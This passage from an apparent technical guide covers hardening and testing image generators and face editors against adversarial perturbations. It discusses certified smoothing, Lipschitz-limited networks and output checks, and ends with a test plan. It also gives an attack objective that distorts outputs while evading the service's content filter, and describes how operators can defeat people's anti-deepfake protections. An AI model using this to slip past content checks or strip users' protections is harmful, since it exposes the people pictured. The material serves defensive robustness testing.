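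That experiment used BigGAN, which produces 128×128 photographs from a latent vector of 128 numbers. Kumar and Goldstein certified changes to this vector with an L2 size of 0.01 to 0.05. A random vector of 128 numbers typically has an L2 size of about 11, so even the largest certified change is less than 0.5% of that. This guarantee could help against slight tampering in transit, but not against a user who chooses the whole vector. Each picture needed at least 12,000 runs of the generator and took about three minutes on one graphics card.

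The guarantee is also narrower than it may sound. It limits how far a perturbation can move the output, but the original output may already have been bad. It applies to the smoothed generator, so the owner has to deploy that version and do the extra runs it needs. It holds only for the chosen size and type of perturbation. The largest L2 size in the paper's autoencoder tests was 1.0, whereas changing every value of a 256×256 colour portrait by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 13.9.

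An owner who mainly wants to keep forbidden pictures out could instead certify a yes-or-no verdict on the output, by treating the generator and a content filter as one classifier. *Position* (2025) gives the radius within which a smoothed classifier's label cannot change:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here $p_1$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, $p_2$ is an upper bound on the probability of the next one, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the filter accepts at least 99% of the noisy runs, then $r$ is about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 256×256 colour portrait, alters each value by a third of one brightness level. The filter could also be wrong about every one of those runs, since the certificate guarantees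 only that its decision is stable. The paper's subtitle states that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

Formal verification also depends on the network used to evaluate the image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test with conditional GANs that generate 32×32 or 64×64 pixel camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance. Contestants connect the generator to a discriminator that estimates the distance, then try to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance when that distance and the latent vector vary within small ranges. A proof would cover only the discriminator's estimate, and a person might still see the vehicle at a different distance.

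Random input makes such proofs harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares two models that predict what a vehicle's camera will see, a conditional GAN and a model with no latent vector. Letting the GAN's two latent numbers vary by 0.08 in either direction widened the range of possible pixel values, and much of the widening was in background regions irrelevant to steering or braking. With the same verification tool, the GAN's robustness intervals were 1.9 to 69 times as wide as the other model's. An owner who wants a provable limit therefore has a further reason to fix the latent vector on the server.

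### Building a limit into the network

A defender can also limit a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) applies such limits to the encoder and decoder of a VAE. The developer decides in advance how much the rebuilt image may change, then trains a VAE that guarantees the change stays within that amount.

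Such limits suit tasks whose output should stay close to the input. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) describes an image denoiser that cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. As the perturbation from a gradient attack grew, this denoiser's output changed much more slowly than the outputs of two ordinary denoisers. A generator that edits or restores faces has a harder task, because it must sometimes turn a small difference in a blurry photograph into a visible one.

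Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, therefore chose a softer limit for their face restorer, LipsFlower. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the direction and speed at which to move a picture from its starting state towards a clean image. One version starts from the poor-quality photograph plus noise. If any change to the network's input changes its prediction by at most $\rho$ times as much, then a change to the photograph changes the final output by at most $e^\rho$ times as much. With $\rho=3$ this factor is already about 20, so the guarantee is useful only for small $\rho$.

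Training searches for perturbations that strongly change the prediction and penalises the network when the amplification exceeds a threshold, but it doesn't enforce a particular $\rho$. The architecture adds further limits. In tests on 3,000 degraded portraits, the output moved on average 0.47 times as far as the input, compared with 0.52 for the same approach without these controls and 3.01 for GFPGAN, the GAN-based face restorer. The controls reduced the largest amplification from 1.74 to 1.16. The approach already had most of its advantage over GFPGAN without the controls, which mainly helped in the worst cases.

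Image quality fell moderately in this version. FID rose from 37.05 to 40.77, and PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, fell by 0.31 decibels. In a second version, which starts from pure noise and uses the photograph as a guide, FID rose more, from 40.24 to 57.04, and average amplification got slightly worse.

Like FGSM, the attack in these tests may make the defence look stronger than it is. It was a black-box search with 20 iterations of two queries each, on images with 786,432 colour values, and it could change each value by at most about 2.5 of 255 levels. It could easily have missed the directions that the network amplifies most, so a tester should repeat the comparison with white-box PGD. Hotegni and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no global guarantee and that they tested only face restoration.

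### Checking the output and attacking the whole system

Since hardening leaves many attacks open, the service should inspect each picture before delivering it. A face editor can check that the picture has no forbidden content, still shows the same person, and includes the requested edit. It can also edit both the upload and a slightly blurred copy and compare the results, since a large difference suggests a perturbation. None of these checks is safe from an attacker who knows about it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as resisting them.

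When a check fails, the service should refuse the request without revealing a score, because an attacker can use scores to estimate gradients. Limiting uploads also helps: according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and 1,000 queries would take 50 days at 20 uploads a day. However, an attacker with many accounts or a copy of the model can avoid the wait.

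Attackers don't always need an optimiser. The guide describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. So a test of an output check should include edits that anyone can make by hand.

The last step is to attack everything together. If $b$ is the service's resizing and blurring and $F$ is the alarm score of its output check, the tester searches for

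$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; d\big(G(b(x+\delta),c),\,G(b(x),c)\big)-\lambda\,F\big(G(b(x+\delta),c)\big)$$

The first term corrupts the picture, and the second keeps the check from flagging it. The tester should try several values of $\lambda$, because a large value may produce harmless pictures and a small one may produce pictures that the check blocks. If any step is random, the tester should average the gradient over many draws.

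### Whose photograph it is

Hardening a face editor helps its operator, but it works against people who perturb their own photographs to prevent unwanted edits. Ruiz and colleagues propose these perturbations as protection from deepfakes, then show how the maker of the editing software can weaken them. The drop from 100% to 37.2% in the share of perturbations that work is a partial success for the operator, but it means that nearly two thirds of the protections failed.

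A network can't distinguish a saboteur's perturbation from one added to protect a holiday picture, because both involve the same computation. The operator can still choose how to respond. Cleaning the photograph and editing it anyway overrides the wishes of the person who protected it, while refusing it prevents both the broken picture and the unwanted edit. But the better the hardening works, the fewer protected photographs will fail visibly and prompt a refusal. The operator could keep the original, unhardened generator as a detector and refuse any photograph that it edits very differently before and after a light blur. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would also reject some photographs that carry no perturbation.

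Many people never perturb their photographs, so the service also needs rules about consent that don't depend on perturbations. The hardened weights also need to stay on the server, because anyone who downloads them can edit protected photographs without following those rules.

### A test plan for a small face-editing service

Suppose a small company lets users upload a portrait and choose one of five edits, such as a new hair colour. The company took a public StarGAN-type generator and hardened it with joint training. The server resizes each portrait to 256×256 pixels, blurs it slightly, edits it and checks the result.

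The tester collects 300 portraits that the generator was not trained on, with permission from the people in them. An attacked portrait fails if the service returns a broken picture for any of the five edits, because an attacker can choose the edit that is easiest to break. A picture counts as broken if its mean squared difference from the normal output is at least 0.05, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, or if a person can no longer recognise the requested edit. The tester counts refusals separately. The limits in the table are examples, and each owner has to set their own according to the possible harm.

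| Test | Attack and budget | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Outside control | Requests with added vectors, seeds and unexpected fields; comparison of the model file with its published design | No field affects the random numbers; no unexplained weights or computation paths |
| Normal use | No attack; hardened and original generator on the same portraits | Raters recognise person and edit in at least 285 portraits, and in at most 6 fewer than with the original; at most 3 refusals |
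| Ordinary damage | JPEG, cropping, masking, and random noise at 8/255 and 16/255 | At most 8 portraits fail |
| Attacker without the hardened weights | Perturbations at 8/255 computed on the public generator and two other editors, cycling through several blurs; also a 1,000-query search on 50 of the portraits | At most 8 portraits fail across the transfer attacks; none in the query search |
| Attacker who knows everything | PGD with 100 steps and five restarts at 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, through all processing and the output check | At most 8 portraits fail at 8/255; results published for every budget |
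| Chosen output | The same attack, aimed at ten harmless pictures that stand in for forbidden ones | No target reaches the user at 8/255 |
| Protected photographs | Two published protections applied to the portraits | The service refuses at least 285 |

If 8 of 300 portraits fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the attack would succeed on fewer than 5% of similar portraits. The white-box test takes up to 3 million gradient computations (300 portraits × 5 edits × 4 budgets × 5 restarts × 100 steps). At 50 a second, that takes about 17 hours on one graphics card, or less if the program stops testing each portrait once it fails.

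Before accepting a good result, the tester has to check that the attack works. With perturbations of up to 64/255, it should break almost every output of the original generator. Doubling the number of steps should barely change the success rate. The white-box attack should also succeed at least as often as the transferred perturbations. If it doesn't, its gradients are probably unreliable.

The service may well fail the white-box test. In the StarGAN experiment, joint training and blur left 37.2% of outputs disrupted at a smaller budget of about 6/255. To reduce that to 8 in 300, the output check would have to stop about 93% of the disrupted outputs while an attacker tries to evade it. The target is even harder to meet because a portrait counts as failed if any one of its five edits is disrupted.

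The owner's next step should depend on which test failed. A user who uploads a perturbed portrait and gets a broken picture has mostly spoiled their own request, so a company might accept more than eight such failures and say so in its report. It should be stricter about attacks that produce an output the attacker chose, because someone could use the service to make a forbidden picture and share it under the company's name. If that test fails, the company should delay the release until a stronger output check stops the same attack. It should also rerun all the attacks after any later change to the weights, the blur or the check.
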